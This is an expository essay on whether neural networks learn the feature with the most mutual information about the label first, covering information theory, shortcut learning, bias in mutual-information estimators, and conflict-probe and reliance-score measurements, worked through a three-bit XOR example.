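# Does a neural network learn the most label-informative feature first? Mutual information rankings of features and where they fail

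## What it would mean for the most informative feature to be learned first

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a string of bits, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most steeply lowers the error on a set of labelled examples.

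Most inputs contain more than one piece of evidence for the right label. In a photograph of a cow, both the animal's outline and the grass under its feet are evidence for the label "cow". Researchers call such things features. A feature is any function of the input, whether a named property, such as colour or shape, or a quantity that arises inside the network, such as the activity of a single neuron. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They give this as the reason earlier work used partly artificial datasets, whose features are easier to specify.

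A common guess about training is that a network first learns, and then relies on, whichever feature carries the most information about the label. Recent papers use a similar intuition. For instance, *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) describes training on a two-variable problem as starting with the coarse, "more obvious" features, meaning the regions of the input where the two classes are most clearly separated. The guess also gains some credibility from statistics, where people have long ranked candidate features by their mutual information with the label and kept the highest-ranked ones. *MINERVA* (2025), which proposes a neural method for doing this, attributes the approach's popularity to its effectiveness, ease of use and grounding in information theory. But statisticians use the ranking to choose which features to give a model, which doesn't establish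 that a network given all of them at once will learn them in the same order.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes out at about 0.469 bits, which has a concrete meaning: an ideal compression scheme could store a long record of its tosses in a little under half a bit per toss.

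Suppose now that someone learns the value of a feature F before guessing the label. The uncertainty that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(Y|F), and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F).

The mutual information between a feature and the label is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent, and it cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y). Unlike a correlation coefficient, it captures any kind of dependence, not only linear dependence.

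Features often carry overlapping information. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|G) = H(Y|G) − H(Y|F,G) accounts for this by measuring how much learning F further reduces uncertainty about Y once G is known. If G is a temperature in Celsius and F is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, I(F;Y|G) is zero, however informative F is by itself.

The ranking sorts features by their unconditional mutual information with the label, I(F;Y), computed separately for each feature. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) call this "mutual information maximisation" in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, which unified two decades of such scoring rules. They note that the usual justification is that mutual information gives upper and lower bounds on the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. The main weakness, they say, is that the method scores each feature without considering the others.

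### An example with three bits

A small artificial problem makes the guess testable. The label is 0 or 1, equally often, and the input contains three bits that matter.

The easy feature is the first bit, which agrees with the label 85% of the time. The hard feature is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the other two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. It agrees with the label 90% of the time, but neither of its two bits helps predict the label without the other. Once the label is fixed, an error in one feature does not make an error in the other more or less likely.

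Each feature is in effect a noisy copy of the label. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces the same set-up with a disk drive that flips each stored bit with a fixed probability, a model called the binary symmetric channel. For a balanced label, the mutual information between feature and label is I = 1 − h(p), where p is the rate at which they agree and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p.

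| Feature | How to compute it | Agreement with the label | Uncertainty left, h(p) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | read one bit | 85% | 0.610 bits | 0.390 bits |
| Hard | XOR of two bits | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

The ranking therefore puts the hard feature first, and not narrowly. Five percentage points of agreement amount to about 36% more information.

The closest precedent is an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). The inputs were 32-bit strings in which 16 bits carried an easier feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a harder one that requires computing an XOR. Hermann and Lampinen fixed the harder feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easier feature's agreement from chance to perfect.

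### Learned first, relied on most, represented most strongly

People who say that networks "go for" the most informative feature may have any of three claims in mind:

- The network learns it first. As training proceeds, this feature is the earliest to begin affecting the output.
- The trained network relies on it most. If one changes this feature and holds the rest of the input fixed, the output moves more than it does for any other feature.
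- The network represents it most strongly. Inside the trained network, this feature accounts for the largest share of the activity, or is the one that a simple classifier can most accurately read off the activations (its decodability).

None of these claims implies the others. In the three-bit example, a perfect reasoner would weigh the two features by their odds, 9 to 1 for the hard feature and 17 to 3 for the easy one. It would always follow the hard feature when the two disagree, and the easy feature would only change how confident it is, from about 98% when they agree to about 61% when they don't. A network could well learn the easy feature in the first few hundred steps, learn the hard one much later, and still end up close to the perfect reasoner. The claim about reliance would then be true even though the claim about learning order is false.

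The strength of a feature's representation is an even less reliable measure of whether a network has learned it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two separate outputs, one for an easy linear feature and one for a hard nonlinear one. The network computed both without error on new data, so it had learned both. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard feature only about 5%. The variance a feature explains can therefore greatly understate its importance to what the network computes.

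Learning order explains only part of why the easy feature dominates. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), where the experiment first appeared, tests this by training the network on the hard feature alone until it has mastered it, then adding the easy one. The gap shrank somewhat, but the easy feature still took up more of the representation. A linear classifier could also read the easy feature from the same layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

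*Inference Dynamics* (2026) sums up several recent studies of network internals, noting that information may be easy to decode from a late layer without affecting the output, and may affect the output before it becomes easy to decode. A high decoding score is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on a feature, and weaker evidence about the order in which it learned its features.

### Why anyone would expect the ranking to work

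The argument for this guess starts from the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over examples. A network that gives each label a probability of 1/2 on every input of the three-bit problem has a loss of exactly 1 bit.

Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, connect this loss to mutual information. Write P(y|x) for the true probability of label y given input x, and Q(y|x) for the network's estimate of it. The mutual information between input and label is the average of log P(y|x)/P(y). If one puts the network's Q(y|x) in place of the true P(y|x), the average can only go down, and it stays the same only if the network's probabilities are exactly right. With M equally common labels, P(y)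 is 1/M, and the reduced average works out as log M − L, where L is the cross-entropy loss. Hence

I(X;Y) ≥ log M − L.

Training a classifier to lower its loss raises a lower bound on the information between input and label. The same bound applies to the information between the network's prediction and the label, since the loss depends on the input only through the prediction. The best achievable loss is log M − I(X;Y).

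The bound can be close to the true value. Qin and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell apart five overlapping clusters of points and used its loss to estimate the mutual information. With one-dimensional data, the estimate was 0.99 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.03 from the true probabilities. With ten dimensions, it was 1.54, compared with 1.60.

Their theorem concerns the whole input, but the same reasoning applies to a single feature. If the network's output depends on the input only through a feature F, its loss cannot fall below H(Y) − I(F;Y). In the three-bit problem, the loss starts at 1 bit. A network that uses only the easy feature can reduce it to 0.610 bits, and one that uses only the hard feature can reduce it to 0.469 bits. The feature with the largest mutual information allows the largest fall in loss, and since training reduces the loss, it seems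 natural to expect the network to learn that feature first.

### How far the loss can fall, and how fast

Qin and colleagues' theorem is about the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach, and their measurements come from networks that had finished training. Neither shows how long gradient descent takes to reach that loss or which features the network learns along the way. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights rather than comparing how informative the available features are. A feature that the network cannot yet compute may contribute almost nothing to that slope, even if it would eventually lower the loss a great deal.

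Mutual information I(F;Y) depends only on how often each value of F occurs with each label, so it is also unaffected by how F is computed. If the three-bit problem supplied the XOR as a single input bit, the hard feature's score would still be 0.531 bits, but the network would no longer have to compute the XOR.

An identity from the feature selection literature helps to locate what is missing. Brown and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the loss of a model that uses a chosen set of features splits into the following parts:

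loss = misfit + I(unused features; Y | used features) + H(Y | all features).

The misfit is the loss that comes from the model's failure to make full use of the features it has. The middle term is the information left in the features it ignores, and the last is uncertainty that no model can remove. Ranking features by mutual information is a way to shrink the middle term. To justify working on that term alone, Brown and colleagues state what they call the filter assumption, that one can pick good features first and build the classifier afterwards. They add that a good set of features will be wasted on a model too simple to express the underlying function.

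This division does not hold during training, because the network finds its features and learns to use them at the same time. At the start, when the network predicts 50/50, the misfit is the full 0.531 bits for the hard feature alone and 0.390 bits for the easy feature alone. The ranking sorts features by how much misfit there is to remove, but learning order depends on how quickly gradient descent removes it, and the identity does not relate the amount to the speed. Experiments have produced networks that rely more on the less informative feature.

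### Terms for describing a mismatch

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the guess conflates. Predictivity is how often the best prediction of the label from a feature alone is right in the training distribution, which is 85% and 90% in the example. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature from its input, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label.

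Predictivity and mutual information rank the easy and hard features in the same order, but the two measures do not always agree. For example, if the label is balanced, a feature that appears in 40% of positive cases and never in negative ones predicts the label correctly at most 70% of the time. It carries about 0.236 bits of information about the label, because the label is always positive when the feature appears. A feature that agrees with the label 72% of the time, with errors spread evenly over both classes, is more predictive but carries only about 0.145 bits.

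Availability is harder to define. Hermann and colleagues vary it by hand, either amplifying a feature so that it takes up more of the input's scale, or nesting it by passing it through layers of random nonlinear transformation that the network must undo. The XOR feature is hard in roughly the same way as a nested feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) instead defines availability through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. A feature is available if its values line up with the kernel's dominant patterns, which means that training fits it quickly. This makes availability measurable on realistic data. But if availability is more or less the speed of learning, then "networks learn the more available feature first" is nearly true by definition, unless availability is measured before training.

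A core feature defines the task. A shortcut feature is correlated with the core feature and easier to extract, but fails when that correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified the shapes by corner, and its accuracy dropped to chance once they moved. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended answer, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut and proposes a comparative one, in which a feature is a shortcut relative to another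 if the model wrongly favours it on examples where the two conflict. In the three-bit problem, the hard feature is defined as the core feature and the easy one is the shortcut.

Some reliance on a shortcut can be sensible, since the shortcut carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare a network's reliance with that of the statistically optimal classifier and count only the excess as bias.

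Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions or features over complex ones that fit as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that "simple" had remained vague, and proposed measuring a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The easy feature needs only one piece, but the XOR needs more because no single straight line separates the cases where two bits match from the cases where they differ.

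## Listing candidate features and estimating their mutual information with the label

In the three-bit problem, we know both candidate features and exactly how often each agrees with the label. With real data, a researcher has to choose which features to score and then estimate their mutual information with the label from a limited number of examples, and either step can change which feature ranks first.

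### Choosing the candidates

Candidate features can be annotated properties of the input, such as the language of a text, or quantities inside a network, such as single neurons and directions (weighted sums of many neurons' activities). Researchers also get candidates from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct another network's activations from a list of numbers called latents. Only a few latents may be nonzero for any given input. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), this restriction often produces latents that each capture a single concept.

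The ranking covers only the features on the list. If a researcher lists the three input bits separately, the first scores 0.390 bits and the other two score zero. The XOR, the most informative of the named features, doesn't appear. Lists of learned quantities can have similar gaps. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that a concept may split across several specialised latents, so that no single latent matches it well. The paper therefore searches for small groups of latents that match a concept together.

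A feature's mutual information with the label also depends on the dataset, so the same neuron can rank first on one dataset and far down the list on another. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for neurons that respond to the names of politicians. If the dataset contains only names, some of politicians and some of other people, a neuron that responds to any political content will score as well as one that responds only to politicians' names. If the dataset contains politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score just as well.

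### Ranking neurons and latents

Gurnee and colleagues also compared mutual information with other ways of ranking neurons. They used seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 yes/no properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French. Here the property is the label Y, and each neuron is a candidate feature F. For each property, they ranked a layer's neurons by each method, trained a simple classifier on the top few, and tested it on new text. They measured the classifier's performance by its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

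| How the neurons were ranked | F1 with the top neuron | F1 with the top eight | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference in average activity between classes | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 s |
| Weights of a classifier trained on all neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

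Mutual information did no better than the difference in averages and took about 110 times as long. With eight neurons, it did slightly worse than the two methods that consider neurons together, perhaps because the top-scoring neurons overlap.

The comparison is somewhat biased against mutual information, though, because Gurnee and colleagues saved computing time by first discarding all but the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference in averages. A neuron that is moderately active on French text and either very active or inactive on everything else could have the same average for both classes, so the filter could remove it even though it carries plenty of information about whether the text is French. Mutual information could therefore find few of the neurons that the difference in averages misses.

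Researchers still use both kinds of score. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) ranks latents by their mutual information with a label that marks responses as harmful or harmless. Because mutual information has no sign, the method adds one based on which class activates the latent more. Two papers on individual neurons, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) and *ConceptTracer* (2026), also start from mutual information, then test whether the scores exceed what chance would produce.

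By contrast, *AbsTopK* (2025) selects latents by the difference in averages, and *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) ranks them by their weights in a classifier. Such weights can change with the number of candidates. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) cites this as a reason to rank latents by their median position over many fits instead.

A high score on any of these measures doesn't show that a neuron matters to the model's output, so *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) favours scores that also include how sensitive the model's prediction is to the neuron.

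### Counting, and features with many values

If a feature has only a few distinct values, a researcher can estimate its mutual information with the label by counting how often each value occurs with each label, treating the proportions as probabilities, and putting them into the formula.

On average, this estimate is too high. Even when a feature has nothing to do with the label, the proportions in a finite sample almost never match perfect independence, and the formula treats every deviation as information. The average excess is roughly

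(number of values of F − 1) × (number of values of Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where N is the number of examples. This follows from a classical result about tables of counts. If F and Y are independent, then 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the product of the two brackets.

With 1,000 examples and a binary label, the excess is about 0.0007 bits for a binary feature, which hardly matters, but about 0.07 bits for a feature with 100 values. An uninformative feature with 100 values would therefore score about as high as a binary feature that agrees with the label 66% of the time.

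The extreme case is a feature that takes a different value on every example, such as a file name or a patient number. Within the training set, the ID determines the label, so its estimated mutual information with the label is a full bit, more than that of either feature in the three-bit problem. Yet it is useless for predicting the label of a new example, whose ID is not in the training set. The formula gives an excess of only 0.72 bits here, because the approximation is inaccurate when each value occurs only a few times.

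Counting is also subject to ordinary sampling noise. With 100 examples of the three-bit problem, the easy feature would score higher than the hard one in more than one in ten samples, even though both are binary and the excess is tiny. *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions* notes that the estimate alone doesn't show how reliable it is. It proposes selecting features by credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability.

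### Correcting for the number of values in encrypted traffic

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, encountered features of this kind when they used information scores to look for shortcuts. They studied software that identifies which application or kind of malware produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. Since the contents are unreadable, classifiers rely on packet timing and header fields, such as addresses and sequence numbers. Many of these fields take thousands of values, and some correlate with the label only because of how the data was collected.

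Wang and colleagues replace mutual information with adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I(F;Y) − E) / (max{H(F), H(Y)} − E),

where E is the average mutual information that remains after randomly shuffling the labels. A unique ID scores one full bit under every shuffle of a balanced binary label, so E is also one bit and the adjusted score is zero. A useless feature with 100 values also falls to about zero.

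The denominator creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose a feature has 100 equally common values and determines a balanced binary label perfectly. Its entropy is about 6.6 bits, so with 1,000 examples its adjusted score is only about 0.14. The easy feature from the three-bit problem would score 0.39, even though it is wrong 15% of the time. The problem is milder in traffic datasets, where the label often has dozens of classes and several bits of entropy. But for ranking features against a binary label, it seems safer to subtract E without dividing.

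Shuffling also treats packets as independent, but packets from one connection share addresses and ports. A number that identifies the connection repeats across its packets and doesn't look like a unique ID, so shuffling only partly corrects for it. Wang and colleagues removed the packet number and the connection index by hand before scoring to avoid misleadingly high scores, which suggests they didn't expect the adjustment to be enough.

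They ranked the remaining fields on 19 public datasets and used their knowledge of network protocols to judge the top ones. A field counts as a potential shortcut if it has a high score, has no meaningful connection to the class, and behaves differently from one setting to another. Network addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three tasks they studied.

A single dataset's score can't show whether a correlation will last, so they also compared fields between a fast, stable network and a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of TCP window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, changed far more between the two networks than that of packet length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length.

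To see whether classifiers used the suspicious fields, Wang and colleagues masked them in six datasets and measured the accuracy of a decision tree and of NetMamba, a pretrained neural network. Masking the addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on all six. In one dataset of VPN traffic, randomising these fields reduced NetMamba's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2%. They report a similarly consistent drop for the field that names the server, but in several of their results accuracy rose.

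In VPN traffic, TCP sequence numbers had similar scores whether Wang and colleagues used the raw values or relative values, which measure only the change from the start of the connection. They concluded that the raw values were not a strong shortcut there. Yet in one VPN dataset, switching to relative values reduced NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 87.0%, but the decision tree's only from 96.6% to 96.2%. Both models had the same information available, so a score computed from the data alone could not have predicted this difference.

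Wang and colleagues justify looking only at the top of the list by arguing that a model can't exploit a field that is independent of the label. That is a reason to expect a shortcut to score above zero, but not to score among the highest.

### Continuous features

A neuron's activity is continuous, so we can't directly count how often each value occurs. The definition of mutual information therefore uses integrals instead of sums. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) explains that computing these integrals requires the joint probability density of the feature and the label, which is unknown for real data.

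One option is to divide the range into bins and count as before. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use the fact that the true mutual information is the least upper bound of the values obtained from all binnings. With unlimited data, coarse bins can therefore understate it but not overstate it. With limited data, finer bins also increase the overestimate from counting. With 1,000 examples and a binary label, ten bins add about 0.0065 bits. If the bins are so narrow that each contains a single example, the binned feature is equivalent to a unique ID.

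Another option is to use nearest neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm of this type that Ross published in 2014, and so did *When Safety Speaks a Language*. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each example, find the few examples with the same label whose feature values are closest, often three of them, and note the distance to the farthest.
2. Count how many examples of any label lie within that distance.
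3. Compare the label's share among these neighbours with its share in the whole dataset.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio and average over all examples.

If the labels are balanced and three of the four nearby examples have the same label, that label's share is 0.75 nearby and 0.5 overall, and the logarithm of their ratio contributes about 0.58 bits. The exact formula replaces the logarithms with a related function that corrects for small counts. The method assumes that ties are rare, but each latent in a sparse autoencoder is zero on most inputs, so programs usually add a little random noise to break the ties.

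The third option is to train a classifier to predict the label from the feature and use its loss, since H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(F;Y). The loss must come from held-out examples, because a classifier that memorised its training set would have zero loss on that set and again appear to find a full bit. Using held-out loss also removes the advantage of unique IDs. The estimate can still be far too low if the classifier suits the feature poorly. For example, a linear classifier given the two bits of the XOR as separate inputs would find almost no information.

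The estimate also depends on using the correct label entropy. Qin and colleagues repeated their test on five clusters of unequal size but still used log 5, the entropy of five equally common labels. With one-dimensional data, the classifier's estimate was 1.11 nats, compared with 1.02 from the true probabilities. The estimate is supposed to be a lower bound, so it should not exceed the true value. The entropy of the labels was about 1.49 nats, while log 5 is 1.61, and this difference is enough to explain the overshoot. A version of the classifier that took the class sizes into account gave 0.96 nats.

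### Limits on measuring large values

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound holds with 99% confidence for every distribution of the data, then for N of at least 50 it will, with probability at least 96%, be no greater than 2 ln N + 5 nats.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. If a variable has far more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. The sample then looks the same whether the variable has a trillion possible values or vastly more, so no procedure can safely certify the larger entropy. Certifying 100 bits of entropy would take at least about 90 trillion samples.

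This limit is a serious obstacle to measuring the information between, say, an image and a network's representation of it, but it hardly matters for ranking features against a label. A feature's mutual information with the label cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a binary label and about 10 bits for 1,000 equally common classes. Both are well below the limit for 1,000 samples, which is about 27 bits.

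### Activations of a deterministic network

A more basic problem is that the mutual information between a network's input and an activation is infinite when both are continuous and the network has no internal randomness. The input then determines the activation exactly. If one divides the activation's range into 2ᵇ equally likely bins, knowing the input identifies the bin, which gives b bits of information, and b can be arbitrarily large. Any finite estimate therefore depends on the bin width or the amount of noise added.

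The mutual information between an activation and the label stays finite, because it cannot exceed H(Y), but it can still be misleading. An untrained neuron could multiply the three bits of the example by 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1 and add the results. The eight possible inputs give eight different sums, so the neuron's activity identifies all three bits. It therefore carries all the information they have about the label, 0.681 bits. The XOR carries only 0.531 bits, so the neuron would rank first without any training.

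Mutual information doesn't depend on how a feature is computed, so it can't distinguish a layer that has organised the input's information usefully from one that has only scrambled it. A single cut-off on the neuron's activity would recover only part of the 0.681 bits, so the score a researcher reports for a learned quantity depends heavily on how they read it out.

### When information and accuracy disagree

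Even with perfect estimates, the most informative feature may not be the most predictive. Suppose a feature reveals a balanced label in half of all cases and gives no clue in the rest. It carries 0.5 bits, more than the easy feature's 0.390. But its accuracy is only 75%, compared with the easy feature's 85%, because half of the guesses in the remaining cases are wrong.

The discrepancy arises because entropy gives extra credit for certainty. For a binary label, the lowest possible error rate e and the remaining uncertainty H(Y|F) satisfy two inequalities:

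H(Y|F) ≤ h(e) and e ≤ ½ H(Y|F).

The first bound is Fano's and the second is Hellman and Raviv's. The noisy copy has the lowest error rate possible for the uncertainty it leaves about the label, and the feature that reveals the label half the time has the highest.

Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen, in *On the Potential Inadequacy of Mutual Information for Feature Selection*, pointed out in 2012 that several papers had wrongly treated more information as a guarantee of fewer errors. In their example, a doctor can run only one of two tests for a disease. The first test gives 0.089 bits of information about the disease and leads to an error rate of 25.5%, while the second gives 0.236 bits but leads to an error rate of 31.6%. The second error rate equals the share of the rarer class, so the doctor would do equally well by ignoring that test and always giving the more common diagnosis.

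About 20% of randomly generated pairs also broke the supposed rule. That figure probably overstates the practical problem, because each member of a pair came from a separately generated problem with its own balance of labels, and someone choosing between features for one task would never make that comparison.

Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, compared features for the same balanced label. In a million artificial pairs at each of several difficulty levels, the more informative feature had the higher error rate in 0.2% to 4.6% of cases. On three real datasets, where they added features one at a time, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 7.8%. The extra error was usually small, and was below 2 percentage points in 95% of the failures on real data. Failures mostly involved features with similar mutual information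 and similar error rates. On two of the three datasets, they were most common at the first step, when the method compares single features, which is the only kind of comparison used in the ranking discussed here.

The two bounds also show when a ranking by mutual information is certain to match the ranking by accuracy. If one feature's highest possible error rate is below another's lowest, the first feature must be more accurate. The three-bit problem doesn't pass this test. Based only on the uncertainty each feature leaves about the label, the hard feature's error rate could be as high as 23.4%, and the easy feature's could be as low as 15%. The hard feature is more accurate, but only because both features happen to spread their errors evenly over the two classes. A feature is guaranteed to be more accurate than the easy one only if it has more than 0.70 bits of mutual information with the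 label.

Accuracy isn't always a better guide than mutual information. Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister (2014), in *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection*, consider a label with 90% of examples in one class. One feature correctly identifies the whole majority class but only half of the minority, for an error rate of 5%. Another identifies the whole minority class but mistakes a fifth of the majority for it, for an error rate of 18%. The second feature has slightly higher mutual information with the label, at 0.20 bits compared with 0.18. Yet if a classifier had only that feature, it would be most accurate if it ignored the feature and always predicted the majority class, which would be wrong 10% of the time and miss every minority case.

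## Measuring which features a trained model uses and when it learned them

To test whether a mutual information ranking correctly predicts which features a network uses or learns first, a researcher needs a second ranking measured from the network itself. The researcher can measure how much the network relies on a feature by changing only that feature and recording how the output responds. Repeating this measurement at many points during training gives the order in which the network learns the features.

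### Conflict probes

A conflict probe is an input on which two features predict different labels. In the three-bit problem, one such input has 1 as its first bit and matching second and third bits. The easy feature predicts label 1 and the hard feature predicts label 0, so a network that outputs 1 has followed the easy feature.

The training distribution may already contain examples on which the features disagree. In the three-bit problem, 22% of examples are like this. A network that always followed the hard feature would score only 61% on them, because the hard feature often disagrees with the label too. Recording which feature the network followed is therefore a better measure of feature use than scoring it against the labels.

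If the features rarely disagree in the data, researchers have to build test examples in which they do. Hermann and colleagues used pictures that combine a land or water bird with a land or water background. They tested networks on 1,000 pictures in which bird and background matched and 1,000 in which they clashed. The matching pictures serve as a control. Low accuracy on both sets may mean only that the birds are hard to recognise, but lower accuracy on the clashing pictures suggests that the network relies on the background.

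A conflict probe shows which of two disagreeing features a model follows, but not how much weight it gives the other. In the three-bit problem, the perfect reasoner follows the hard feature on every conflict probe, even though the easy feature still changes its confidence. The log-odds of its answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities) measure both features' effects. Flipping the hard feature changes the log-odds by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, and flipping the easy one changes them by 2 ln(17/3), or about 3.5.

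### Randomising a feature

Another test is to shuffle one feature's values across examples, so that it no longer carries any information about the label, and measure how much worse the network does. Shah and colleagues used this kind of test in their work on simplicity bias. For the perfect reasoner, the results are:

| Test data | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 0.319 bits |
| Easy feature randomised | 90% | 0.683 bits |
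| Hard feature randomised | 50% | 1.075 bits |

Judged by accuracy, the reasoner makes no use of the easy feature. The loss shows that it does.

Randomising the easy feature raises the loss by about 0.36 bits, but the feature adds only 0.15 bits of information once the hard one is known. The loss rises by more than 0.15 bits because the reasoner still treats the randomised bit as evidence, and so is often overconfident. Randomisation therefore measures how much a trained network depends on a feature, which can exceed the information the feature adds. Measuring that added information would require training another network without the feature.

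Both tests have a weakness when two features nearly always agree in training. Separating the features produces inputs unlike the training data, so the network's response may partly reflect how unusual those inputs are.

### The reliance score

Hermann and colleagues combine the results of many probes into a single number. Their artificial data has two continuous features, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Within each class, each feature follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on +m for one class and −m for the other. The best way to guess the class from one feature alone is to use the feature's sign, and the feature's predictivity is how often that guess is right. Predictivity is 85% when m = 1.04 and 90% when m = 1.28.

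After training, they test the network on a grid of 900 probes, which combines 30 evenly spaced values of each feature between −3m and +3m. If ŷ is the network's decision on a probe, coded as +1 or −1, and n is the number of probes, the score is

reliance = (1/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ).

The first sum measures agreement with a rule that uses only the shortcut, and the second measures agreement with a rule that uses only the core feature. A score of +1 means that the network follows the shortcut alone, and −1 means that it follows the core feature alone. (Hermann and colleagues write 2/n instead of 1/n, which gives the same range if the decisions are coded as 0 and 1.)

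The two rules give the same label on half of the grid. If the network also gives that label there, those probes cancel out and the score reduces to 2c − 1, where c is the share of conflict probes on which the network follows the shortcut.

A network's score means little until one knows what the best possible classifier would score on the same probes. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 85%, the core feature has 90%, and the two are unrelated within each class. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible, adds up the evidence from both. If u and v are the shortcut and core values in multiples of their own m, it answers "+" whenever 1.07u + 1.64v is positive. On a small grid of 16 probes, its decisions are:

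| | u = −3 | u = −1 | u = +1 | u = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = +3 | + | + | + | + |
| v = +1 | − | + | + | + |
| v = −1 | − | − | − | + |
| v = −3 | − | − | − | − |

The optimal classifier's decisions match the shortcut-only rule on 10 of the 16 probes and differ on 6, so the first sum is 4. They match the core-only rule on 14 and differ on 2, so the second sum is 12. The score is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5. The classifier follows the shortcut on two of the eight conflict probes, those where the shortcut is strong and the core feature is weak.

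Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. The optimal classifier here scores −0.5, so a network with the same score would have no bias, even though it sometimes follows the shortcut against the core feature. A network that ignored the shortcut would score −1 and have a bias of −0.5, because it discards useful evidence. One that classified by the sign of 2u + v would score +0.5 and have a bias of 1.

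The optimal score depends on how the features are correlated. Two features that both predict the label are correlated across the dataset even if they are unrelated within each class, and this alone makes some reliance on the weaker one optimal. Extra correlation within a class makes the shortcut less useful, because it then tends to be wrong on the same examples as the core feature. On the full grid, the optimal score is about −0.34 with no within-class correlation and about −0.69 at the correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues used in their main experiments. At a correlation of about 0.81, the best classifier gives the shortcut no weight.

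The score has two limitations. It depends only on the network's decisions, not its confidence, so in the three-bit problem it would be −1 both for the perfect reasoner and for a network that ignored the easy feature. It also gives every probe the same weight, including those in the corners of the grid, where both features are strong and opposed, even though such inputs would almost never occur in training.

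### Decodability and use

Researchers often test how well a simple classifier can predict a feature from a network's activations, instead of changing the network's inputs. High accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the feature, since a linear classifier could read the easy feature even from the untrained network mentioned earlier.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a physics model that, among other tasks, reconstructs the direction of a particle. Setting one interpretable latent to zero increased the direction error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that were active equally often. Whether the network uses a feature can depend on the task, since a latent that doesn't matter for direction may matter for another task.

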